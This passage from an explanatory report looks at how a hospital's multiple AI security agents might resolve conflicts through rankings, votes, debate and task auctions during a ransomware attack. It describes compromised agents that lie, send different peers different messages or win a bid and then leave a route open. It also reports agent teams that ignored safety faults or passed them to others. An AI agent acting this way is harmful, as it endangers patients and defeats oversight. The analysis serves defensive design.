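The Tupolev's manual shows how easily one document can contain contradictory rules. A hospital's rules are more likely to be spread over several documents. Its security policy might require staff to isolate any computer that is encrypting files, while its clinical policy might forbid disconnecting a machine that supplies urgent results. Each rule is sensible on its own, but they conflict if a laboratory server that supplies urgent results starts encrypting files.

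Contradictions can also arise when no two rules conflict directly. Suppose the security team puts containment before keeping services running, the clinical team puts services before evidence, and the legal team puts evidence before containment because it wants to watch what the attacker does. Each preference is defensible, but together they form a circle in which every option loses to another. An arbiter that compares proposals two at a time could keep comparing them indefinitely, or choose whichever option it compared last.

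A computer can find many of these problems in advance by checking the rules against every combination of conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone has confirmed the attack, whether a patient urgently needs the service, and whether the route to the backups is open, give only eight combinations. Twenty conditions give about a million, which a program can still check. The people who wrote the rules then have to fix any case where the rules permit no action or require two incompatible ones. The check can't find a conflict that depends on a condition nobody listed.

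Some organisations settle contradictions with a convention, such as that a prohibition overrides an instruction. This would have required the Tupolev's crew to stop descending, since the manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS. At the hospital, it would keep the laboratory server connected throughout the attack, because the clinical policy is phrased as a prohibition. The convention removes the contradiction, but the outcome depends on how someone happened to word a policy.

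Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter approach for aircraft. An untrusted program may operate only in conditions for which the designer has provided a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. A hospital could likewise stop its agents from acting alone in any situation where its rules give no single answer. It would then need a safe default action for when no decision is reached in time, because the attack would continue while someone consulted the policy.

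### A top-ranked agent that is wrong

A ranking does not make the winning agent more accurate. If the endpoint agent ranks first and one in five of its isolations is a mistake, the hospital will carry out every mistaken isolation, however good its other agents are. That is a serious problem given how often the models in Barnes's simulated incidents took containment actions against healthy targets.

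Ranking hazards reduces the dependence on one agent, but whoever classifies the hazard effectively decides the conflict. The availability agent could report nearly any interruption as a danger to a patient, either because it is too cautious or because an attacker has influenced it. A predictable ranking helps the hospital's staff prepare, but an attacker who knows it could choose to hide somewhere the ranking protects, such as a server that the operating theatre depends on.

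The arbiter should therefore verify the classification. Before accepting that a patient is in danger, it could check the operating theatre's schedule, provided that neither the agent nor someone controlling the laboratory server can edit it. A cap on isolations would also limit the damage from a mistake. EVAA checks its own health and whether its data are consistent, and has a second switch for deciding what to do when those checks fail.

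Nagarajan and colleagues also require the components that keep an untrusted function within bounds to meet the same level of assurance that the function would need on its own. A program that can override everything else therefore needs at least as much testing as whatever it overrides. TCAS follows a fixed procedure that engineers can examine. Similar assurance is much harder to give for a language model, whose answer may change between two identical runs, so a simple program that applies written rules is a better candidate for the top of the ranking.

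### Switching back and forth

Even correct priorities can produce an unstable response if an estimate keeps crossing the threshold for action. Suppose the hospital isolates the server whenever the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5, and new evidence moves the estimate from 0.52 to 0.48 and then to 0.53. The hospital disconnects the server, reconnects it and disconnects it again. Each reconnection gives ransomware another chance to spread, and each isolation interrupts the test results.

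The usual remedy is to make it harder to leave a state than to enter it. The hospital could isolate the server above 0.5 but reconnect it only below 0.1. It could also keep each action in force for a minimum time, or call the operator after the second reversal. For the same reason, Nagarajan and colleagues warn designers to prevent frequent switching between an aircraft's normal and recovery functions.

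These remedies have a drawback, as the Überlingen collision shows. TCAS could reverse its commands if the aircraft moved the wrong way, but only under conditions designed to prevent frequent reversals. At least 9 seconds had to pass after the first command, and at least 4 had to remain before the predicted collision, which left a window of about 23 seconds. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. Both were descending at almost the same rate and were still less than 100 feet apart in height 8 seconds before they hit, so TCAS did not reverse its commands.

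A hospital that requires every isolation to last at least thirty minutes could have the same trouble if the surgical patient starts bleeding in the tenth minute. The minimum should not apply when a higher-ranked hazard appears after the action begins and the arbiter has verified it.

### What the hospital lacks

The aviation rule resolves a much simpler conflict than any rule for a hospital network would. TCAS selects either a climb or a descent, at a standard rate of 1,500 feet a minute that it can raise to 2,500. The hospital's agents can isolate, block, disable, copy or restore any of several thousand computers and accounts, and the order of these actions matters.

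Aircraft hazards are also easier to predict than an attacker's next move, and their consequences are clearer. A collision between two aircraft is always a disaster, but the effect of isolating a server can range from a nuisance to fatal harm, depending on when it happens.

These differences limit what a fixed ranking should decide. It can settle whether to close the route to the backups during a suspected attack, or whether to copy a server's memory before restoring it, because the right choice rarely depends on which patients are being treated. It is poorly suited to deciding whether the laboratory should stay connected while somebody is in surgery.

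The coordination between aircraft is the hardest feature to copy. Europe and the United States had made TCAS mandatory before the Überlingen collision, and units bought by different airlines could coordinate opposite manoeuvres. The hospital's agents may come from companies that share no such protocol. Until they do, the hospital could build some coordination into its own arbiter by treating related actions as one plan. If isolating the laboratory server depends on moving the wards to a standby, the arbiter should prepare the standby and isolate the server only once the standby works. If the standby fails, the arbiter has to reconsider the isolation, because isolating the server without a working standby could leave the surgeons with no results.

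## Can agents settle it by voting or discussion?

Under a fixed ranking, the top agent's mistakes take effect even when every other agent objects. A vote would let the others overrule it, but the hospital has to choose the question carefully. If the four agents vote for their own proposals at 02:00, each proposal gets one vote and none wins. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) says that votes work well when there are few possible answers and scatter when there are many. Suppose the hospital instead asks three of its agents a yes-or-no question that all of them can investigate: is someone attacking the laboratory server?

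### Why a majority can beat its members

The French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that there are two options, that all voters are equally accurate and right more than half the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

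Suppose each of the three agents is right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five such agents, the majority would be right 94.2 per cent of the time, and with nine, 98 per cent.

The theorem works in reverse when voters are usually wrong. If three agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. An agent that is accurate on average could easily do that badly on incidents where an attacker has planted evidence, and voting would then be less accurate than relying on one agent.

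Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. The hospital's agents may read the same logs and run on the same language model.

Suppose the three agents share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, and each agent is right 80 per cent of the time either way. The majority is right in 80 per cent of the shared cases and 89.6 per cent of the independent ones, which averages to 84.8 per cent. If the agents always share a verdict, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

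Dependence between agents affects unanimous verdicts more. A unanimous verdict is wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time when the agents are independent, but about 14 per cent of the time when they share a verdict half the time. An operator who treats unanimity among such agents as near-proof will be wrong far more often than expected.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. In a simulation where models with the same error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94 per cent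 of the time.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and some sentences are ambiguous, so a few of these shared mistakes may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found about the same overlap when models chose the better of two answers.

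Newer models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A vote can only choose an answer that one of the models gave, so no voting rule could have scored above 94.8 per cent. Similarly, in the alert investigations by Tsegai and colleagues, all five approaches dismissed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts, so no vote among the five could have caught more than 88 per cent of the 225.

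Voting often produces far fewer right answers than the agents have between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The models' confidence may not reveal these shared mistakes. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

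Buying agents built on different companies' models may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models whose inner workings researchers can inspect. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

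A formula they use explains why. If two agents have error rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

For two agents that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance of a shared mistake from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving both error rates instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2 per cent. The hospital would usually gain more from more accurate agents than from more varied ones, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models also tend to overlap more.

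Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The hospital could ask each agent separately whether the rewriting is an attack and whether it is harmless. If two agents answer yes to both questions, they must share at least one mistake. The check misses agents whose wrong answers don't contradict each other, and well-planted evidence would probably produce such answers.

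All of these tests gave the models the same material. If agents search different systems, their mistakes may be more independent, but a vote can then override evidence that only one of them found. For example, if the maintenance schedule contains the answer and only the availability agent has seen it, two other agents can still outvote that agent.

### Giving better agents more votes

If the agents differ in accuracy, they shouldn't have equal votes. For a yes-or-no question with independent mistakes, the best weight for an agent with accuracy p is

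ln(p/(1 − p)),

a formula that *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits to Nitzan and Paroush. It follows from the arithmetic of odds. If an agent is right with probability p whether or not there is an attack, its "yes" multiplies the odds of an attack by p/(1 − p), and its "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the hospital can add up the votes.

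An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One that is right 60 per cent of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. The 90 per cent agent therefore outvotes two 60 per cent agents, whose weights add up to 0.81.

If one agent is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a simple majority vote is right only 79.2 per cent of the time. A weighted vote should therefore follow the best agent even when both others disagree with it, because the best agent is right in four out of five such cases. Six independent agents at 60 per cent would have enough combined weight to overrule it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that weighted voting beats the best agent whenever the others' combined weight is greater than that agent's own.

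The formula assumes that an attack and a harmless event are equally likely beforehand. If only one such alert in ten is a real attack, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A "yes" from the 90 per cent agent raises them to 9 to 9, so the probability of an attack is one half. The hospital has to include the starting odds in the sum, or it will isolate too many healthy machines.

Weighted voting also requires an estimate of each agent's accuracy. The direct method is to replay past incidents whose outcome is known and count how often each agent is right. This takes many incidents, because an agent that is right on 45 out of 50 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 79 and 96 per cent, which gives a weight between about 1.3 and 3.1. An agent with any weight in that range outvotes two agents that are 60 per cent accurate, but at the lower end it loses to four of them.

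Overall accuracy can also mislead. An agent that dismissed all 1,247 alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues would have been right 82 per cent of the time without catching an attack. The hospital should measure accuracy on attacks and on harmless events separately, and weight an agent's "yes" and "no" votes differently. It would have to repeat these measurements whenever a vendor changes the model behind an agent, since the newer models in OpenSec behaved quite differently from the older ones.

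Another method estimates each agent's accuracy from how often the agents agree with each other, without any known answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, start by guessing which answers are right. They estimate each model's reliability from that guess, use those estimates to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates are stable. Nine small models combined this way answered 76.9 per cent of 1,560 questions correctly, which was 2 percentage points better than the best single model and about as good as combining them with weights based on known answers.

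This would save the hospital a lot of work, but the method assumes that, for any given correct answer, the models make mistakes independently. If several agents share a mistake, the method rates them as reliable because they agree, and rates the agent that got it right as unreliable. An attacker who can mislead two agents in the same way could therefore raise their weights. In Kohli's results, even weights based on the correct answers closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the nine models and nine independent voters.

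### How majorities can contradict themselves

Votes can also conflict with each other when a decision depends on more than one question. Suppose the hospital's rule is to isolate the laboratory server only if the activity is malicious and the wards can spare the server. Three agents answer both questions and then apply the rule:

| | Is the activity malicious? | Can the server be spared? | Isolate? |
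|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forensic agent | Yes | No | No |
| Availability agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's judgments are consistent. Two of the three think the activity is malicious, and two think the hospital can do without the server, so under the rule the hospital should isolate it. But two of the three vote against isolation. The result depends on whether the arbiter counts votes on the two conditions or on the action.

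The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces this paradox to legal scholarship on courts, where judges can disagree in the same way about whether someone broke a contract. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts how List and Pettit later turned it into an impossibility theorem. Roughly, no voting rule can treat all voters and all the connected questions alike and still guarantee consistent results whenever each voter's own answers are consistent.

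The hospital therefore has to decide in advance whether to count votes on the conditions or on the action. Suppose each agent is right 80 per cent of the time on each condition, and their mistakes are independent. When the server should be isolated, voting on the conditions isolates it 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the action does so 70 per cent of the time. When the activity is malicious but the wards can't spare the server, voting on the conditions wrongly isolates it 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent for voting on the action.

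Voting on the conditions thus catches more attacks but causes somewhat more harm to the wards. It also leaves a clearer record, because the operator can see which condition was in doubt. The hospital can also have different agents or people judge each condition, which is useful because an agent that is good at recognising ransomware may have no knowledge of surgery.

### Reaching agreement when an agent may be faulty

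In the methods described so far, a central arbiter counts the votes once. Some systems instead let the agents see each other's answers and revise their own until they agree, so it matters when the system ends the discussion.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the example of three agents working out the next number in a sequence. They answer 17, 17 and 13, a majority for 17. After they read each other's reasoning, one agent finds an error in its own, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, the wrong number.

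Their protocol, Aegean, accepts an answer only if enough agents support it for several rounds in a row. If it had required two agents to agree for two rounds, the early majority for 17 would not have been enough. The hospital could use the same rule for actions that are hard to undo, such as the restore, but extra rounds take time. On competition mathematics, the slowest of three models took about six minutes per round, and the hospital has only ten minutes before the attack could reach the backups. Aegean partly avoids this delay by cancelling the slow agents once enough of the others agree.

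Aegean's guarantees assume that a failed agent stops responding. A compromised agent may keep responding and lie, or tell different agents different things. Computer scientists have studied this harder problem since around 1980, and the classic result is that tolerating B faulty agents requires at least 3B + 1 agents in total. The hospital's four agents could therefore tolerate one compromised agent, and the hospital would need seven to tolerate two.

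Three agents can't reliably settle a disagreement by voting if one of them lies. Suppose the endpoint agent tells the forensic agent that it votes to isolate, but the availability agent says the endpoint agent told it the opposite. The forensic agent can't tell whether the endpoint agent gave two different answers or the availability agent misreported the endpoint agent's vote. If a fourth agent also reports what it heard, two honest reports can outvote a false one.

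The result assumes that every agent can reach every other agent directly, that messages arrive intact and on time, and that the recipient knows who sent them. An attacker inside the hospital's network might be able to make any of these assumptions false. The result also guarantees only that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, and agents told to "reach consensus" may not follow such a procedure.

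In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested this with 15 honest agents that had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, and added faulty agents that tried to prevent agreement. The condition allows up to seven faulty agents with this many honest ones. But in one set of tests, the honest agents all agreed in seven of ten runs with no faulty agents, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four. More rounds didn't help. With six faulty agents, the honest agents never agreed, even after 30 rounds.

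Honest agents agreed in 90 to 100 per cent of runs when a program filtered the numbers they received. Before an honest agent made its next proposal, the program removed the highest and lowest of those numbers, as many from each end as there were faulty agents. The filter still worked when it was set for six faulty agents and there were fewer, so a defender needs to know only the most faulty agents there could be, not the exact number.

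The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and a stronger one might do better without the filter. The faulty agents also chose numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler adversary could choose numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

More importantly, the agents in this game could agree on any number, whereas at the hospital agreement is useful only if it is correct. Suppose four agents put the probability of an attack at 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.95. A filter that removes the highest and lowest values leaves 0.30 and 0.35. This is sensible if a compromised agent reported 0.95 to cause an unnecessary containment. But if the agent reporting 0.95 is the only one that has found the attacker's second account, the filter removes the most important report. The filter also cannot choose between isolating a server and disabling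 an account, because actions have no highest or lowest value.

### Whether discussion improves on a plain vote

Discussion could fix the problem of the unseen maintenance schedule. If the availability agent shows it to the other two, they can revise their judgments before they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sharing evidence makes voters less independent but usually makes each of them more accurate.

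Most experiments with language models have tested a more limited kind of discussion, in which agents see each other's answers but share no new evidence. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate with a single vote, using five copies of a model and questions from seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, one agent averaged 72 per cent, the best form of debate 74 per cent and the plain vote 77 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62, 70 and 72 per cent. Longer debates did slightly worse than short ones.

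Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If each agent updates its belief by counting the others' answers as votes, right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. An agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in a given debate, but on average it doesn't change. Debate can therefore help only if good reasoning persuades agents more than bad reasoning does.

Discussion sometimes helps. Ruan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B exchange answers and reasoning with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. On competition mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose from 3 to 54 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 70 to 72. A flawed proof is fairly easy to recognise after seeing a correct one, but evidence about an attack is usually less conclusive. Copies of one model can also learn less from each other than a weak model can from a strong one.

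Discussion can also lose evidence. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), facts that some agents had at the start dropped out of the discussion. Some groups then reached wrong judgements that the underlying model had avoided when it saw all the facts. The groups also drifted towards the position the model already favoured. At the hospital, the availability agent might mention the schedule in the first round, but by the third the group might be discussing only ransomware.

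The hospital could avoid much of this by having the agents exchange original records instead of opinions, with a program that keeps every record visible until the decision. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes a related method of finding where the agents' reasoning diverges and examining the evidence there, however many agents are on each side. For the laboratory server, that would mean checking whether the attacker has another way in.

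### Why a safety lead worked better than mutual critique

Agents can also discuss an action at length without any of them taking responsibility for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

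The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The difference was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents.

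Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on the sepsis teams. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the five models.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead could change any part of the program and had to make sure the finished version met the safety goal. Averaged across models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team, though the effect was uneven for two models. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable.

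The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents in ordinary teams tested the whole program less often and, when they found that it missed patients, more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. A statistical analysis attributed 76 per cent of the safety lead's benefit to whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained the gap less clearly on the news task.

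Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With the older Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the whole team raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent.

This matters for the hospital's agents because each has a narrow job. Asking them to criticise each other's proposals may only produce four sets of comments. One agent that is responsible for checking the combined plan, and allowed to change it, is more likely to notice that the restore would erase the memory. But the study covered only Claude models, which were building software or writing proposals together, not responding to an attack under time pressure with conflicting goals.

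The measure of success also favoured one side of the trade-off. Catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients at higher cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard. If the hospital made its endpoint agent the safety lead, it would probably get more isolation regardless of the effect on the wards, so the lead's written requirements would have to cover the patients as well as the network.

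### What a vote can and cannot decide

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes, such as whether ransomware is running on the laboratory server or whether the midnight backup is clean. Voting is a reasonable way to settle these questions if the agents have shared their evidence, are usually right, and don't all make the same mistakes.

Even then, somebody has to choose how many votes are enough. With three independent agents, each right 80 per cent of the time, the hospital has these options:

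| Votes needed to declare an attack | Real attacks detected | Harmless events declared attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Three of three | 51.2% | 0.8% |

A simple majority suits a hospital that considers a missed attack and a false alarm equally bad and equally likely. A hospital about to lose its backups might act on a single vote, and one with a patient in surgery might require all three. The agents can't choose this threshold by voting, because they would first need a rule for how many votes that decision requires.

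The problem is worse when the agents vote directly on whether to isolate the server. The endpoint agent and the availability agent may both put the probability of an attack at 0.3 and still vote differently, because the endpoint agent gives more weight to the spread of the attack and the availability agent gives more weight to the blood tests. If the hospital then buys two more endpoint agents with the same priorities, isolation wins by three votes to one, even though nobody has learned anything new about the attack and the patients need their blood tests as much as before.

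Weighting votes by accuracy doesn't solve this, because no past incident can show that an agent was right about how much an hour without blood tests matters. The agents can vote on whether the activity is malicious. They can also check some of the facts that determine whether the wards can spare the server, such as the surgery schedule and the state of the standby. But the people responsible for the patients should decide how much risk to accept for them, regardless of how many agents are on each side.

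## Should one agent assign the work, or should agents claim and bid for it?

Suppose the people responsible for the patients have decided that, during a suspected attack, the hospital will disable the suspicious account and close the route to the backups. If the endpoint agent and the availability agent both try to disable the account, the route may stay open. An arbiter can prevent this by assigning each job, or the agents can divide the jobs themselves by claiming or bidding for them.

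### Commanders and claims

A commander is one agent that collects the others' reports and tells each of them what to do. It can compare whole plans, so it might send the endpoint agent to close the route even though that agent is also the best at disabling accounts. But a commander is a single point of failure, as Lott and Honary point out in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a comparison of methods for dividing work among robots. If ransomware cuts the commander off from the network, the other agents get no orders, and a compromised commander can misdirect all of them.

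When agents claim jobs, no agent assigns them. Each agent reserves a job on a shared list before starting it, and the others skip any job that is already reserved. Teaching slides from UT Austin show how coding agents can do this with ordinary folders. An agent tries to create a folder named after the job. If the folder already exists, the attempt fails and the agent picks another job. Creating the folder checks and reserves the job in a single operation, so two agents can't both find it free.

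An agent may crash after claiming a job, so a claim should expire unless the agent renews it. If the endpoint agent has to renew every ten seconds and a claim lapses after thirty, a crash delays the job by about half a minute. With a fifteen-minute claim, the attack could reach the backups before another agent could take over. But a short claim can also expire while a slow agent is still working. That agent may then use old information to finish the job after another has taken over, as a delayed program did in the Amazon outage. To prevent this, the hospital could number its claims in order and have the firewall refuse any command with a lower number than the latest claim.

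Products can mix the two designs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a team of coding agents share tasks and message each other under central management.

### An auction with two agents and two jobs

A claim goes to whichever agent asks first, which may not be the one best placed to do the job. In an auction, agents bid according to how well they could do it. Choi, Brunet and How published a version that needs no auctioneer in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). Suppose the two hospital agents score the jobs out of 10 for how quickly and reliably they could do them:

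| | Disable the account | Close the route to the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent | 9 | 7 |
| Availability agent | 8 | 3 |

The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each agent bids on the job it scores highest. Both choose the account, with bids of 9 and 8, and each records its own bid as the highest so far.
2. The agents exchange their records and keep the higher bid for each job. Both records now show that the endpoint agent has bid 9 for the account.
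3. The availability agent gives way and looks for another job on which it can beat the recorded bid. Nobody has bid for the route, so it bids 3.
4. The agents exchange records again. Nothing changes, so each starts its job.

If two bids are equal, a fixed rule, such as favouring the lower-numbered agent, breaks the tie. The agents agree on the winner without a commander because they apply the same rules to the same bids. But while a bid is still in transit, two agents may both believe they have won.

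The result has no duplicates, but it may not have the highest possible total score. Here the chosen pairing scores 12, while the opposite pairing would have scored 15. With one job per agent, the total is always at least half of the best possible. Each time the auction awards a job, it rules out at most two pairings from the best plan, one involving that agent and one involving that job. Neither can score more than the winning bid, or the auction would have awarded it first. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites the same guarantee for a version in which each agent can take several jobs.

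### Four defenders guarding a region

The most direct comparison of these designs using language models comes from a simulated perimeter defence. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh had four defenders guard a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. A defender could chase an intruder, hold a station near the region, or scout for undetected intruders. Catching an intruder put the defender out of action, so a team had to avoid wasting defenders. Each agent on both sides queried Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, once a second.

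The study compared three teams. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned each defender a task. In the auction team, each defender scored its possible tasks with a fixed formula, its model adjusted the scores within narrow limits, and the defenders then ran the 2009 auction. The independent team used the same scores but did not exchange bids, so each defender took the task it had scored highest.

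Every team played from 30 starting positions, against both numbers of intruders, under five network conditions, for a total of 900 episodes. The first network was perfect, the second lost 30 per cent of exchanges at random, and the third lost the same share in bursts. In the fourth, the defenders had short-range radios and had to relay messages. In the fifth, one compromised defender reported a false position for an intruder.

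Over the four conditions without false reports, intruders got into the region in these shares of episodes:

| Team | Two intruders | Four intruders | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 7% | 23% | 15% |
| Commander | 10% | 53% | 32% |
| Independent | 3% | 54% | 29% |

The auction team's overall rate was 17 percentage points lower than the commander team's (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 24) and 14 points lower than the independent team's (6 to 22). The commander team's rate was 3 points higher than the independent team's, but the interval runs from 5 points lower to 11 points higher, so either design could be better.

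Nearly all of the auction's advantage came from episodes with four intruders. When there are only two, two of the four defenders can chase the same intruder and still leave enough to cover the other. The independent team had the fewest breaches in those episodes, though the difference from the auction team could be chance.

Delay can't fully explain why the auction team had fewer breaches than the commander team. Some episodes ended with an intruder still on its way, and these might have become breaches later. With four intruders, the auction team had 28 breaches and 32 unfinished episodes out of 120. Even if all 32 had ended in a breach, its total would have been 60, below the 64 the commander team already had.

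### What each team got wrong

The study checked once a second whether two defenders were committed to the same task. On the perfect network, they were in 0 of 2,035 checks of the auction team and 1,288 of 1,896 checks of the independent team, or 68 per cent. When defenders choose independently, several who know about the same intruder tend to chase it, because the scoring formula gives pursuit of any known intruder at least 1.2 before deductions and holding a station no more than 0.55. In one episode, all four defenders chased the same intruder. Across the four conditions without false reports, known intruders went unchased 42 per cent of the time with the independent team and 13 per cent with the auction team.

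The independent team differs from the auction team only in not exchanging bids, so comparing the two gives good evidence that settling who does what helps. The comparison with the commander team is less well controlled. That team had almost no duplicate commitments, and it left known intruders unpursued 14 per cent of the time, about the same as the auction team.

The commander's weakness was scouting, which its model chose for only 16 of 39,077 tasks. Its defenders mostly waited at their stations, and intruders were out of every defender's sight 59 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent against the auction team. The auction team's formula gave scouting a value, while the commander's model assigned tasks directly. Part of the auction's apparent advantage may therefore come from how people wrote the formula.

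### Lost messages and false reports

This table shows how many percentage points each network problem added to a team's breach rate, compared with the perfect network. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Network problem | Auction | Commander | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random message loss | +2 (−13 to +17) | −2 (−16 to +13) | +2 (−11 to +14) |
| Message loss in bursts | 0 (−15 to +15) | +10 (−6 to +26) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
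| False reports | +5 (−6 to +16) | +12 (−4 to +27) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Short radio range | −2 (−13 to +10) | +18 (+1 to +36) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

The commander team suffered most from three of the four problems, but only the effect of short radio range is clearly distinguishable from chance. Short range probably hurt the commander team because only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. In the auction design, a defender cut off from its team can still act on its own scores.

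Poor communication still caused problems for the auction, with duplicate commitments reappearing in 27 per cent of checks when radio range was short. Lott and Honary also found that an auction in which robots plan several jobs ahead became unreliable as messages were lost. A method in which every robot calculates the full assignment for itself remained stable in every condition they tested. Their robots had no opponents and no language models, but the result suggests that some other decentralised method might work better than the auction.

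The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes, and members of the auction team did so in 50 of 60. But with four intruders, false reports raised the auction team's breach rate by 13 percentage points and the commander team's by 7, though both figures are very uncertain.

The compromised defender was also easier to deal with than many attackers would be. It changed one intruder's reported position, but it never lied in its bids and was never the commander. An attacker who controlled a hospital agent could bid 10 to close the route to the backups and then leave it open. The auction's rules would require the honest agents to give way. The hospital could limit the damage by putting a time limit on the winner's claim to the task and by checking the firewall directly to see whether the route is closed.

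### How much freedom to give the model

In the main experiment, each of the auction team's models could only choose one of four sets of weights for the formula, mark an intruder as low, medium or high priority, and name up to three preferred tasks. Ullah and colleagues then let the models set all 12 weights themselves and multiply the value of chasing each intruder by any number from 0 to 2.

With the low-cost model, breaches rose from 15 to 53 per cent of episodes, an increase of 38 points (30 to 45). Once the model knew about an intruder, it typically put more weight on known threats and less on scouting and covering the region. Intruders then went unseen 53 per cent of the time, up from 41. The auction still assigned each task to the highest bidder, but the bids were worse.

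GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, did much better with the same freedom. On the perfect network with four intruders, its team had breaches in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 of 30 for the low-cost model's team. With restrictions, the low-cost team also had breaches in 7 episodes. The study did not test the stronger model with restrictions, so we don't know whether the freedom helped it. A hospital using a low-cost model would do better to fix the scoring formula in advance and let the model adjust it only slightly.

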